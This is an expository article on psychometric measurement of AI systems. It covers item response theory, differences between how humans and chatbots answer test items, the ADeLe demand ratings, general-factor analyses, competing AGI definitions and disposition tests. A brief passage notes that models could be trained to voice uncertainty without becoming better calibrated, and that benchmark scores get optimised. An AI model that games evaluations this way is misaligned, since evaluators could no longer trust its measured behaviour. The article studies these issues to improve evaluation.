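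The data do not determine what the abilities are, either. We could replace verbal and spatial ability with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. X's profile would become (1.4, 1.4) and Y's (1.4, −1.4). If we also adjusted the items' discriminations, every prediction would stay the same. The new profiles describe two systems with equal general ability and opposite leanings, while the old ones describe a verbal specialist and a spatial specialist. To choose between them, researchers usually specify in advance which items measure which abilities, so the abilities named in a profile partly reflect their theory.

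### What the scale can mean

The one-ability formulas have a similar ambiguity, because their predictions depend on ability and difficulty only through a(θ − b). Take any positive number k and any number m, and replace θ with kθ + m, b with kb + m, and a with a/k. Then

(a/k) × [(kθ + m) − (kb + m)] = a(θ − b)

so every predicted probability stays the same, and no test result can show which version is right. With k = 10 and m = 100, a system of ability 1 facing an item of difficulty 0 and discrimination 2 becomes a system of ability 110 facing an item of difficulty 100 and discrimination 0.2. Its chance of success is still 88%.

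Abilities of 1 and 2 become 110 and 120 on the new scale. The second system seems twice as able as the first on the old scale, but only 9% more able on the new one. With k = 1 and m = −1, the abilities become 0 and 1, and the ratio is undefined. So an ability of zero and "twice as able" have no meaning in the model.

Comparisons between gaps do survive this kind of rescaling. If the gap between two systems is twice the gap between two others, it remains so for every k and m. But this depends on using the logistic curve. If we write ability as u = e^θ and difficulty as v = e^b, the two-parameter formula becomes

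P = uᵃ / (uᵃ + vᵃ)

which makes exactly the same predictions. Abilities of 1, 2 and 3 become 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so equal steps turn into growing ones. The choice between these scales is a convention. Statements about success on a particular item are safer, because they hold on every scale. For example, one system's odds of success on an item may be three times another's.

Further theory could supply a more meaningful scale. *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026) describes a model of learning whose equations for how knowledge changes over time fix the scale's zero and unit. However, it reports that ordinary observational data were not enough to recover the model's parameters reliably.

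### Dependence on who takes the test

Researchers usually set the average ability of the tested population to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. An ability of 1.6 then means 1.6 standard deviations above that population's average. Three systems with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 on some fixed scale would be rescaled to −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If we added three much weaker systems, each at −3 on the fixed scale, the middle system's rescaled ability would rise from 0 to 0.96, even though what it can do hasn't changed.

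If IRT's assumptions hold, this is only a change of units, and anchor items can correct for it. *An item response theory evaluation of the Light and Spectroscopy Concept Inventory* (2017), an analysis of an astronomy test, explains that under these assumptions ability estimates do not depend on which items a student answers, and item estimates do not depend on which students answer them. But the assumptions may fail if different populations find different items hard.

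There is evidence that people and language models find different questions difficult. *RIDE* (2025) estimated the difficulty of 2,000 mathematics questions from the answers of 35 language models. These estimates had a correlation of only 0.34 with human ratings of difficulty, where 1 would mean that both put the questions in the same order. Some of the mismatch may arise because the human data are ratings, not results from people who took the same test. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) likewise found little or no positive correlation between IRT difficulty and human-based measures of difficulty on most of the datasets it examined.

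*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) points out that someone could also distort the population by adding many copies of a system that solves only a small group of hard problems.

### Does an item work the same way for people and machines?

People and machines can be placed on one scale only if a person and a machine of equal ability are equally likely to succeed on each item. This property is called measurement invariance, and *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems human tests, explains that valid comparisons between populations depend on it. If a person and a machine both have an ability of 1, and an item has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, both should succeed 73% of the time. If the machine succeeds 88% of the time, the item is in effect one unit easier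 for machines. Psychologists call this differential item functioning.

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) compared 931 students with six chatbots on a 22-question chemistry test, which each chatbot took 20 times. For each question, they used the score on the other questions as a measure of ability, and checked whether students and chatbots with similar scores had different chances of answering it correctly.

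The main method, based on logistic regression, flagged ten of the 22 questions. Four favoured the chatbots, including one on the conservation of matter that chatbots got right 98% of the time and students 48%. Six favoured the students, including one with an incomplete diagram of particles in a solution, which students got right 92% of the time and chatbots 48%. The flag on one of these six was unreliable, because the method also flagged that question in several trials that compared students with other students.

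A second method flagged 17 questions, including all ten of these, but gave the opposite direction for those ten. The raw scores support the first method, so the second set of results probably contains a sign error. The study is also smaller than it looks, because 20 attempts by one chatbot are not the same as 20 different test-takers.

No check of this kind can detect a difference that affects every item equally. If all items are s units easier for machines, then

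a(θ − (b − s)) = a((θ + s) − b)

and the results are exactly what we would see if machines were s units more able. *Accounting for Measurement Bias* (2025), a paper on ranking countries in school surveys, shows that such a shift for each group remains undetermined even after researchers have fixed the scale. They therefore have to assume that some items, or the items on average, are fair to both groups. Zeinfeld and colleagues rely on such an assumption when they treat equal scores on the other questions as equal ability.

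### Curves for a single agent

Calculating difficulty from the task itself avoids this dependence on other test-takers. Researchers can then study one agent alone by plotting its success rate, ψ(h), against difficulty, h, to produce an agent characteristic curve. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues drew similar curves for classifiers in 2016, but estimated difficulty with IRT. One classifier was among the best on easy and medium items but second worst on the hardest, which its overall accuracy of 93% did not reveal.

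Hernández-Orallo and colleagues summarise the curve with two numbers. Capability measures how much the agent can do, and is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Generality measures how close the curve comes to a single step, with success on every task up to some difficulty and failure on every task beyond it. It is the reciprocal of the spread, S:

S = √(2 ∫ h·ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

generality = 1 / S

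Here are three agents on a test with difficulties spread evenly from 0 to 10:

| Agent's results | Average score | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on everything up to 5 and nothing above | 50% | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Succeeds half the time at every difficulty | 50% | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Fails everything up to 5 and succeeds on everything above | 50% | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

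An average score would rank the three agents equal. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) argues that evaluators need the curve because an average changes with the mix of easy and hard tasks. High generality also makes an agent more predictable. If the first agent in the table solves a task, it will solve every easier one.

Generality can reveal specialisation even if nobody has divided the test into subjects. An agent that knows no geometry will fail easy geometry questions while solving harder algebra questions, which increases its spread and so lowers its generality. But generality does not measure how much an agent can do. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) notes that an agent that is perfect up to difficulty 2 has the same infinite generality as one that is perfect up to difficulty 5.

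Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied these measures to the results of 48 people and 12 computer programs on letter series from the C-test. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions had high capability but lower generality than most people. They solved some difficult series that fitted their method but failed simpler ones that didn't, which is why high scores on the C-test were misleading.

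A generality score applies only to the tasks in the test. In the 2011 comparison between people and Q-learning, the two had similar capability, but Q-learning had higher generality. This means only that Q-learning's successes were more concentrated on the easier tasks, within one narrow kind of environment.

Low generality can also mean that the measure of difficulty is wrong. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which ten rats had to distinguish a new odour from up to 72 earlier ones, and measured difficulty by the number of odours to remember. Most of the rats had low generality, since their success depended little on that number. Their memories may be erratic, or the number of odours may not be what makes the task hard for a rat.

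Even a good measure of difficulty leaves a choice of scale. Suppose each additional unit of difficulty doubles the search effort. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 has a capability of 5, and an agent that solves 40% of everything up to difficulty 10 has a capability of 4. If we measure difficulty in search steps instead, the limits become 32 and 1,024 steps, and the capabilities become about 32 and 410, which reverses the ranking.

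## What have psychometric methods found in current AI systems?

Drawing a characteristic curve requires knowing how difficult each task is. A program can calculate this for a letter series, but not for a question about contract law or a patient's symptoms, and AI benchmarks consist mostly of such questions. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead had a language model rate each question separately for every ability it might require. Their method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), is among the most thorough attempts to apply the ideas of universal psychometrics to language models, and Hernández-Orallo helped design it.

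### Rating what a question demands

ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and modelling other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge, from natural science to everyday customs. The last two cover features that make a question harder without requiring more of any ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in textbooks, in tests or on the internet. Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need to answer. For example, ten simple additions require no more quantitative reasoning than one, but they have more volume and more chances for error. ADeLe also records separately how hard the answer is to guess, which is 75% for a question with four options.

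Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A rubric describes each level and gives three examples. In one well-known test of social understanding, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne then moves it to a box. The question of where Sally will look for the marble might be level 4 for modelling other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing almost 290,000 ratings. Five people also rated a sample of the questions and agreed on consensus ratings. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with these at 0.86 on average, and at 0.75 or more on every scale. This shows that people and the model applied the rubrics in much the same way, but not that the ratings capture what makes a question hard for a machine. That depends on how well the ratings predict results.

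### From ratings to an ability profile

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues use only questions that are no more demanding on any other scale. They fit a logistic curve to the model's success rate at each level, and the model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. For knowledge of natural science, 3,785 questions qualify. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B answers 62% of them correctly and has an ability of 4.3. If a tester added hundreds of copies of each level-5 question, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. Unlike in IRT, the estimate also doesn't depend on other models' results.

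Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models, of which OpenAI's o1 was the strongest. A model's knowledge depended mainly on its size. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did better at logic, mathematics, picking out relevant information and modelling other minds. However, only about 300 questions tested the ability to model other minds. The largest model in a family performed about as well as the second largest.

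The profiles are least reliable for the strongest models. The collection has few questions at level 5, and o1 answered 84% of all the questions correctly, so its abilities lie at or beyond the top of the range the data cover. If a model succeeds on 90% of questions at level 4 and 80% at level 5, a logistic curve through those two points falls to 50% at level 6.7. With 85% at level 5, the curve would fall to 50% at level 8.7, so five percentage points would raise the model's estimated ability by two levels. Zhou and colleagues stabilize the curve by adding an artificial point, with a success rate of zero at level 20, which carries half the total weight. This prevents wild estimates, but it makes the highest ability estimates depend partly on an assumption about questions that don't exist.

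They also describe ability as a ratio scale, on which 4 is twice as much as 2. Level 0 has a definite meaning, but a ratio scale also needs evenly spaced levels, and success rates alone can't show that the rubrics' levels are.

### Predicting success on new questions

For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would answer it correctly. They compared it with a similar classifier that used numerical summaries of the question's words, and with a language model trained to make the prediction from the full text.

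They measured success by AUROC. This is the probability that a predictor, given one question that the model answers correctly and one that it gets wrong, assigns the higher chance of success to the first. A predictor that guesses scores 0.5. The averages below give more weight to the more accurate models:

| Questions to predict | ADeLe ratings | Word summaries | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
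| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

The ratings predict performance no better than the trained language model on familiar tasks, but they predict it better on unfamiliar ones, which is good evidence that they capture something general about difficulty. However, predictions for reasoning models got much worse on unfamiliar benchmarks. The figure for o1 fell from 0.853 to 0.710, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.882 to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues suspect the collection has too few questions hard enough for the best models.

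Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the version published in *Nature* in 2026, reports that the method is about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure probably comes from these two models' AUROC values of 0.882 and 0.870. If so, it isn't the percentage of correct predictions, and it applies to new questions from familiar tasks.

The predictions support the ratings more directly than the ability profiles, because the classifier learned from the ratings and the model's past results, not from the profiles. Six of the ratings predicted results almost as well as all of them. The scales are therefore useful for prediction, but that is little reason to think a language model has 18 separate abilities.

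### Is there one general ability?

ADeLe's designers chose its list of abilities in advance. Factor analysis instead identifies a few underlying quantities that account for the differences between many test scores. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a general intelligence, g, explains why human abilities tend to correlate. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores.

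Studies of language models have mostly found an even stronger general factor. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), estimated that a general factor accounts for 65.6% of the variation across 12 tests. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reports 75% for eight sets of tests in Danish. Krakauer found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also found a general factor in the results of 156 models on ten benchmarks.

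A single factor does not always explain the results well. Burnell and colleagues, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Together these accounted for 82% of the variation, but the largest accounted for only 33%. Ilić and Gignac found that a single factor did not fit their data well, so they added a narrower one for knowledge, reading and writing.

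A large general factor doesn't require a general ability. Suppose each test score is the sum of two parts, one that depends on the model's size and one that is specific to the test, and that size accounts for 80% of the variation in every score. Any two tests then have a correlation of 0.8, and the first component of five such tests accounts for

(1 + 4 × 0.8) / 5 = 84%

of the variation. Among models of equal size, the correlations would vanish and the first component would account for only 20%.

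Something like this probably inflates the published figures. In Krakauer's sample, later models generally beat earlier ones on everything, so release date alone would produce high correlations. He adds that the models learn from overlapping internet text, and that companies try to improve their scores on well-known benchmarks. A bigger or newer model may have more of some general capacity, or it may have learned more about every subject, and correlations can't distinguish the two. Ilić and Gignac prefer to call their finding general achievement instead of general intelligence, a distinction close to Chollet's between skill and the ability to acquire it.

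Krakauer also thinks the general factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when reasoning models arrived. That would fit with growing specialisation. But the second group contains only four models, so the first component must account for at least a third of the variation whatever the scores are. Scores on several benchmarks were also close to the maximum by then, so the remaining differences between models were mostly small and accidental.

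In an essay on its method, the ADeLe Team explains why factor analyses of AI systems disagree. Factor analysis detects an ability only if the systems in the sample differ in it, so an ability that every model has, or every model lacks, won't appear. Human abilities have a stable structure, but the population of AI models changes every few months, and the factors may change with it. The results also depend on which benchmarks the researcher includes.

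However, the ADeLe Team goes too far in calling it inconsistent to believe both that models have only one to three underlying abilities and that their abilities are uneven. Suppose three models score 90, 80 and 70 on a test of knowledge and 40, 30 and 20 on a test of memory. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so one factor accounts for all the differences between the models. Yet every model scores 50 points lower on memory than on knowledge. Factor analysis describes how models differ from one another and doesn't measure how uneven each model's abilities are.

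Some public capability indices, including one Epoch AI introduced in late 2025, come from fitting a one-dimensional item response theory model to benchmark results, and so assume a single ability.

### Scoring machines on a list of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes the abilities to test from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from decades of factor analyses of human tests. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and narrow skills at the bottom.

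The score has ten equal parts: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. A system that gets full marks on every part scores 100% and counts as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 and GPT-5. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes the resulting profile as jagged, with high scores in areas that depend on knowledge but a critical weakness in storing long-term memories.

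Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, writes that many current models score 0% on long-term memory storage, and objects that equal weights make this failure look minor. A system loses only ten points out of 100 for it, although a person who could never retain anything new would struggle with almost every kind of work. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes averages that penalise low scores more heavily. If a system scores 90% on nine abilities and 10% on the tenth, its ordinary average is 82%, its geometric mean is 72%, and its harmonic mean is 50%. The same profile can therefore look close to human level or only halfway there, and the test results don't determine which average to use.

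It is also unclear what some of these abilities mean for a machine. Zhou and colleagues left working memory and processing speed out of ADeLe because they thought these were uninformative about AI systems, yet *A Definition of AGI* gives them a fifth of the total score. Long-term memory depends heavily on whether the software around the model saves notes and retrieves them later. Reynolds regards such retrieval as a way of faking memory, but for a user, the system being tested is usually the model together with that software.

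In June 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published scales on which experts assign levels to AI systems directly, instead of calculating them from test results. The ADeLe Team accepts that this approach is simpler and may suit policymakers, but argues that any list of abilities should have to be validated by showing that it predicts results.

None of these profiles covers GPT-6 Astra or the other models that did so well on ARC-AGI-3 in late 2026. The 15 models in the original ADeLe study go up to o1. Microsoft also reports reasoning gains for GPT-5, the latest model it mentions, and the scores in *A Definition of AGI* stop at GPT-5 too. A weakness found in 2025 may therefore have shrunk or disappeared.

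### Do the tests measure the same thing in machines?

A test designed for humans can mislead even if a machine takes it under the same conditions. The chemistry test that favoured chatbots on some questions and students on others was one example. Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar pattern in three psychological tests of particular mental functions. They gave the tests to ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and compared the results with those of small groups of people.

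One was a test of spatial working memory. Tokens are hidden in boxes, and the player opens the boxes one at a time, trying not to return to any that can no longer hold a token. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 on average, and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models instead had difficulty using information they were given. They always had the record, but several still scored close to zero on the hard version with images. In one comparison, adding a text description to the image raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99, although the text contained no new information.

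Switching the boxes between text and images made no significant difference to people but a large difference to models. The same score can therefore reflect a memory lapse in a person and trouble reading a picture in a model. This is the kind of result one would expect if measurement invariance fails, though with only 11 people it isn't a formal test.

In Raven's matrices, another of the tests, the test-taker has to find the missing piece of a pattern. People scored 81% on a version with images and about 44% on one with text, while models did better with text. This comparison is weaker, because the two versions used different puzzles and the human results for images came from an earlier study. When models had to write the answer to a text puzzle instead of choosing from eight options, GPT-5's score rose from 54% to about 61%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 56% to about 39%.

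Tests designed for AI systems have problems of their own. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks are supposed to measure with the abilities their questions measure according to the ratings. It scored each benchmark by dividing the number of abilities on both lists by the number on either. SciBench, a test of scientific problem-solving, scored highest at 40%, and nine of the 14 scored zero. A benchmark can score zero even when its questions require the abilities it is supposed to measure. If the questions all require about the same amount of an ability, they can't show how much of it a model has.

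Confusion about what a benchmark measures can also create false disagreements. Microsoft notes that the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another, because the second demands far more. One person could cite the first score to argue that AI can reason, while another could cite the second to argue that it can't.

Contamination, where a model has seen the test questions in training, affects IRT estimates as well as percentage scores. Suppose an AI model would normally answer half of a set of questions correctly, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the set. It will score 60%. If every question has a difficulty of 0, the Rasch model will estimate the AI model's ability as 0.4 instead of 0. If most of the other AI models tested have memorised the same questions, the analysis will underestimate the difficulty of those questions, and it will be impossible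 to tell why from the results. ADeLe's atypicality scale is meant to help with this, but GPT-4o, which rates the questions, can only judge whether a question looks common, because it can't inspect another model's training data.

### Measuring dispositions as well as abilities

Two systems with the same abilities can still differ in, for example, whether they admit ignorance or invent an answer, and whether they correct a confident user's mistake or agree with it. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) proposes measuring such dispositions in a profile called a "Machine Mindprint". It would cover, among other things, how well a system's confidence matches its accuracy, how easily users can sway it, whether it tracks the sources of its information, and whether it behaves consistently across contexts.

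A tester could measure suggestibility by asking the same question several times while varying how confidently the user states a wrong answer. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin warn that a fixed set of such questions would soon lose its value, because developers could train models to give answers that look good. A model can learn to say "I may be wrong" without getting better at judging when it is wrong. They therefore want tests that generate new situations, adapt to the system's answers, and follow its behaviour over long interactions.

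Ordinary IRT doesn't suit dispositions, because it assumes that more is always better. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A very cautious system will take the first, and a reckless one the third. To succeed, a system needs a level of risk aversion between two limits, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues build this into the formula:

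P = A / [(1 + e^(−a(x − l))) · (1 + e^(−a(u − x)))]

Here x is the system's disposition, l and u are the item's lower and upper limits, and a determines how sharply the probability of success falls outside them. A scales the probability so that it reaches 1 halfway between the limits. When the limits are close together, a is adjusted so that the probability is about 0.5 at each limit. If there is no upper limit, the formula becomes the ordinary two-parameter model.

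They applied it to risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and the tendency to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. For each disposition, they wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions, easy enough that wrong answers would rarely reflect a lack of ability. The 12 models they tested differed considerably when given no special instructions. Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 for risk aversion, which is strongly risk-seeking on a scale from about −3 to 3, while Llama 3.3 scored 0.78.

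They then tested whether dispositions help predict results on six existing benchmarks, including law school and college entrance exams. When the predictor had already seen questions from the same benchmark, adding dispositions to ADeLe's ability ratings made no significant difference. On unfamiliar benchmarks, adding them raised the AUROC by 0.019 on average and improved predictions for 10 of the 12 models. The gain is small, but dispositions probably matter less on exam-like questions such as these than in long tasks or in dealings with people.

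Dispositions were also easy to change. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues gave each model instructions that ranged from strongly encouraging a disposition to strongly encouraging its opposite. In most cases, the measured disposition correlated with the instructions at 0.9 or more. A disposition measured under one set of instructions may therefore be a poor predictor of how the same model will behave under another.

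## Do the definitions rank the same systems in the same order?

In people, earning rewards, learning efficiently and scoring well on tests usually go together, so it rarely matters which one "intelligence" refers to. Four systems show how widely these abilities can diverge: a chess program trained on millions of games, a large language model with fixed weights, a human infant, and an ideal learner that has had no experience yet. Nobody has tested all four on one scale, so the placements below are inferences from the definitions.

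### Four systems

The chess program earns close to the maximum reward at chess, but chess adds very little to the universal sum because its rules take a fairly long program to specify. The chess program is useless in other environments. A simple agent that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward would get a higher total score, because it gains a little in almost every environment.

The program's training procedure also does badly on learning efficiency. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) counts all the relevant new information a learner receives as experience, including what it fails to retain. Suppose good play takes 1,000 bits to describe, and each game gives the learner 10 new bits, of which it retains 0.001 bits. It needs a million games to learn to play well, and receives 10 million bits from them, which is 10,000 times the length of the solution. Its ratio of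 difficulty to priors plus experience therefore cannot exceed 1/10,000. The finished program has no score because it is a skill program.

A chess program's measured ability depends on the scale, since it is superhuman at chess but scores zero at understanding language. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo want a universal test to produce a score even for a flea faced with a sudoku, so they would give the chess program a zero on a language test rather than say the test does not apply.

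The language model would earn far more reward than the chess program. In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent is anything that chooses its next action based on the history so far, so a model with fixed weights can still respond to rewards recorded in its context. Psychometric methods suit the language model well because its abilities don't change during testing, and it would score highest of the four on most scales.

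Its learning efficiency is harder to determine. Chollet calls a trained network that only produces outputs a skill program. A skill program can have a working memory and adapt to new situations within its task, so adapting to a prompt is not enough to make the model an intelligent system in his sense. If we treat it as one anyway, it scores close to zero on tasks it could already do when the test began, and may score high on tasks that are new to it.

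An infant would fail almost every item in an ability test. But Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2013), in *On potential cognitive abilities in the machine kingdom*, observe that we usually judge animals, including humans, by what they could become. They use "potential ability" to mean how quickly and how probably a system will attain an ability, and the infant does very well by that measure. Hernández-Orallo (2017), in *Cognitive Development and Potential*, likewise calls it short-sighted to treat the subjects of a test as unchanging.

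The infant probably does well on learning efficiency too, although its score depends on what counts as a prior. Chollet wants to control for innate knowledge, such as the expectation that objects persist, but not for innate learning strategies, which he regards as part of intelligence. He admits that the boundary is partly subjective, and an inborn navigation mechanism could fall on either side. Universal intelligence gives the infant no clear rank, because the infant is helpless in an environment that gives its reward in the first hour, and in one that spreads the reward over decades, it will be an adult by the time it receives most of it.

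The measures disagree most about an ideal learner such as AIXI, the idealised agent that maximises universal intelligence. AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence score before it has observed anything, because the formula includes the reward it will earn by learning. But it then knows no words, faces or laws, and would fail any test that requires them. Its potential ability is high, but Hernández-Orallo asks whether a universal Turing machine, essentially a general-purpose computer, could also acquire any ability with the right education and unlimited time. If it could, potential ability would distinguish AIXI from an ordinary laptop with enough memory only if the measure took learning speed into account.

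On learning efficiency, the ideal learner may rank above or below a person, depending on how much of the solution the training supplies. Suppose a puzzle's solution is 100 bits long. A person who starts with 40 of those bits and gets the other 60 from examples solves the puzzle with a ratio of at most 0.6. The ideal learner starts with none and receives the same 60 bits, so it fails and scores zero unless it happens to guess the other 40. If longer training supplied all 100 bits, the ideal learner could reach a ratio of about 1, while the person's would still be at most 0.6. Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, so a tester who follows his advice would not rank these two.

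| System | Reward earned | Learning efficiency | Measured ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Very low | Very low for the training procedure, no score for the program | Superhuman at chess, zero almost everywhere else |
| Language model | Well above the chess program | No score, or one that varies with the task | High on many scales |
| Infant | No clear verdict | Probably high | Low, with high potential |
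| Ideal learner | Highest possible | Anything from zero to the maximum | Near zero at the start |

Even the last column does not fully rank the systems. The infant recognises faces better than the chess program but plays chess worse, and their profiles do not determine which is more able overall without weights for the two abilities.

### A human scale or a universal one

The choice of weights remains disputed. Chollet disagrees with universal psychometrics and with Legg and Hutter because they try to measure all intelligence on a single absolute scale. He argues that a human frame of reference is "necessary" because intelligence is always relative to a scope of tasks, and the tasks that matter to humans are the only scope we can now meaningfully assess.

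Part of his case comes from the no free lunch theorem, which holds that all methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. Suppose a learner sees two bits and must predict the third. Across all eight sequences of three bits, any rule is right half the time. The rule "repeat the last bit" does better only if sequences that end in a repeat are more common than the rest. A learner therefore needs assumptions that suit its problems.

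This does not rule out a universal scale. Hernández-Orallo points out that the theorem requires special conditions, such as every problem being as likely as its opposite, and that real problems are unlikely to meet them. If simple patterns are more common than complicated ones, some methods are better on average. Chollet grants that the theorem's "every possible problem" does not describe our universe, but he thinks human intelligence could not cope with every task our universe does contain.

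Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and throw well, so a statistician would find a general factor of fitness. That factor would not show that a fit person could handle the surface of Venus. Intelligence tests likewise include only tasks that people can do, so a general factor in their results does not show that human intelligence is universal. Small changes to a task can expose its limits. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but at finding the longest route they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest point.

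Universalists reply that a human yardstick is useless for comparing systems unlike us. In The Conversation in 2011, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe asked how anyone could measure both children and adult dogs without using humans as the baseline. A test made of human tasks shows how far a dog falls short of a person, but misses anything that dogs do better. And if people can do every task in the test, two machines that surpass people may both get full marks, however different they are. In *Rooting for Ratiocentrism* (2017), Hernández-Orallo proposes using intelligence instead of humanity as the point of reference, including in discussions of superintelligence.

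Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compare existing intelligence tests to early thermometers, which people built before they could say exactly what temperature was. They would rather derive the test from a definition. But the comparison also supports Chollet's position, because crude thermometers were useful, and physicists needed them to reach a better definition of temperature.

The universalist objection is stronger against tests that stop at human performance than against a human scope, meaning the tasks that people perform or value. Designing vaccines matters to people, for example, but human performance doesn't limit how well a machine could do it. Chollet expects that machines could generalize better than people within the human scope, or have a wider scope, and would count either as intelligence beyond ours. His approach leaves out skill at tasks that people neither perform nor value. A universal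 scale would include it, but universal tests have a poor record so far, since the 2011 experiment failed to separate people from Q-learning. For now, the human scope is more useful than the universal one, as long as nobody mistakes it for a neutral one. Chollet notes, for example, that markets and biological evolution fit widely accepted definitions of intelligence, but that people don't call them intelligent, because they aren't human enough.

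### Shared methods

The two camps are closer on how to build a test. Both give the designers most of the credit for a chess program's success. Hernández-Orallo writes that it was Deep Blue's research team, with the help of a powerful computer, that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov. Chollet regards universal psychometrics as part of a more promising approach than giving machines human IQ tests. Following psychometrics, he wants tests to use many unfamiliar tasks and testers to show what a high score predicts. He would leave out reading, writing and other acquired abilities, because an efficient learner should have no trouble acquiring them.

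Both also try to account for the difficulty of tasks, and Chollet describes his generalization difficulty as related to Hernández-Orallo's measure, which is the effort of constructing a solution. The two measures can still diverge. Suppose the easiest policy to find for sorting lists is 30 bits long and takes 1,024 steps. By Hernández-Orallo's measure, the task's difficulty is 30 + log₂ 1,024 = 40, whatever examples the learner has seen. But its generalization difficulty falls as the training includes more long lists.

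### One body of evidence, several verdicts

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) differ in the same way. In June 2026, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* sorted them into five families by what each counts as an achievement, and added a sixth position that rejects any single definition. It applied all six to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

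| Family | What it counts | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Tasks on which the system beats people | Yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Economic | Work the system could take over | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Levels of capability | Depth and breadth of performance | "Emerging" AGI, short of "Competent" |
| Psychometric | Parity with the adult across a full profile | No |
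| Learning efficiency | Efficient learning of unfamiliar tasks | No |
| Deflationary | Nothing | Rejects the question |

Suppose a system beats a well-educated adult on nine abilities out of ten but can't form lasting memories. Counting the wins gives nine pieces of evidence for the claim, but under the psychometric definition the one failure refutes it. If intelligence is defined as learning efficiency, the nine wins are weak evidence until we know how much training and built-in knowledge produced them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that the claim is persuasive partly because it combines an easy test, winning at selected tasks, with a standard that sounds demanding, the well-educated adult.

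The claim in the table is a reconstruction, but people defend similar ones. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* discusses a 2026 article, co-written by the philosopher David Danks, which argues that AGI has already arrived if we make fair comparisons and avoid anthropocentric bias. The dispute over human scales can therefore directly affect whether we conclude that AGI has arrived.

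The table's ratings are based on evidence from 2024 and 2025, and at least one reason for them is out of date. The "no" under learning efficiency relied on low scores in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition, which the best 2026 entries far surpassed. One author also selected, grouped and rated the definitions without checking whether other raters would agree. This weakens the individual ratings more than the main finding, which requires only that reasonable definitions give different answers about the same system.

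### Is it only aptitude for puzzles?

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also reports how defenders of learning-efficiency tests answer the objection that these tests measure only aptitude for one kind of puzzle. The defenders argue that the puzzles are diverse and easy for people, so a machine that fails them must have a real gap in its abilities. The paper rightly calls this argument reasonable, but the argument only supports conclusions about systems that fail. A system that passes may be a good learner in general, or it may only be good at puzzles with coloured grids.

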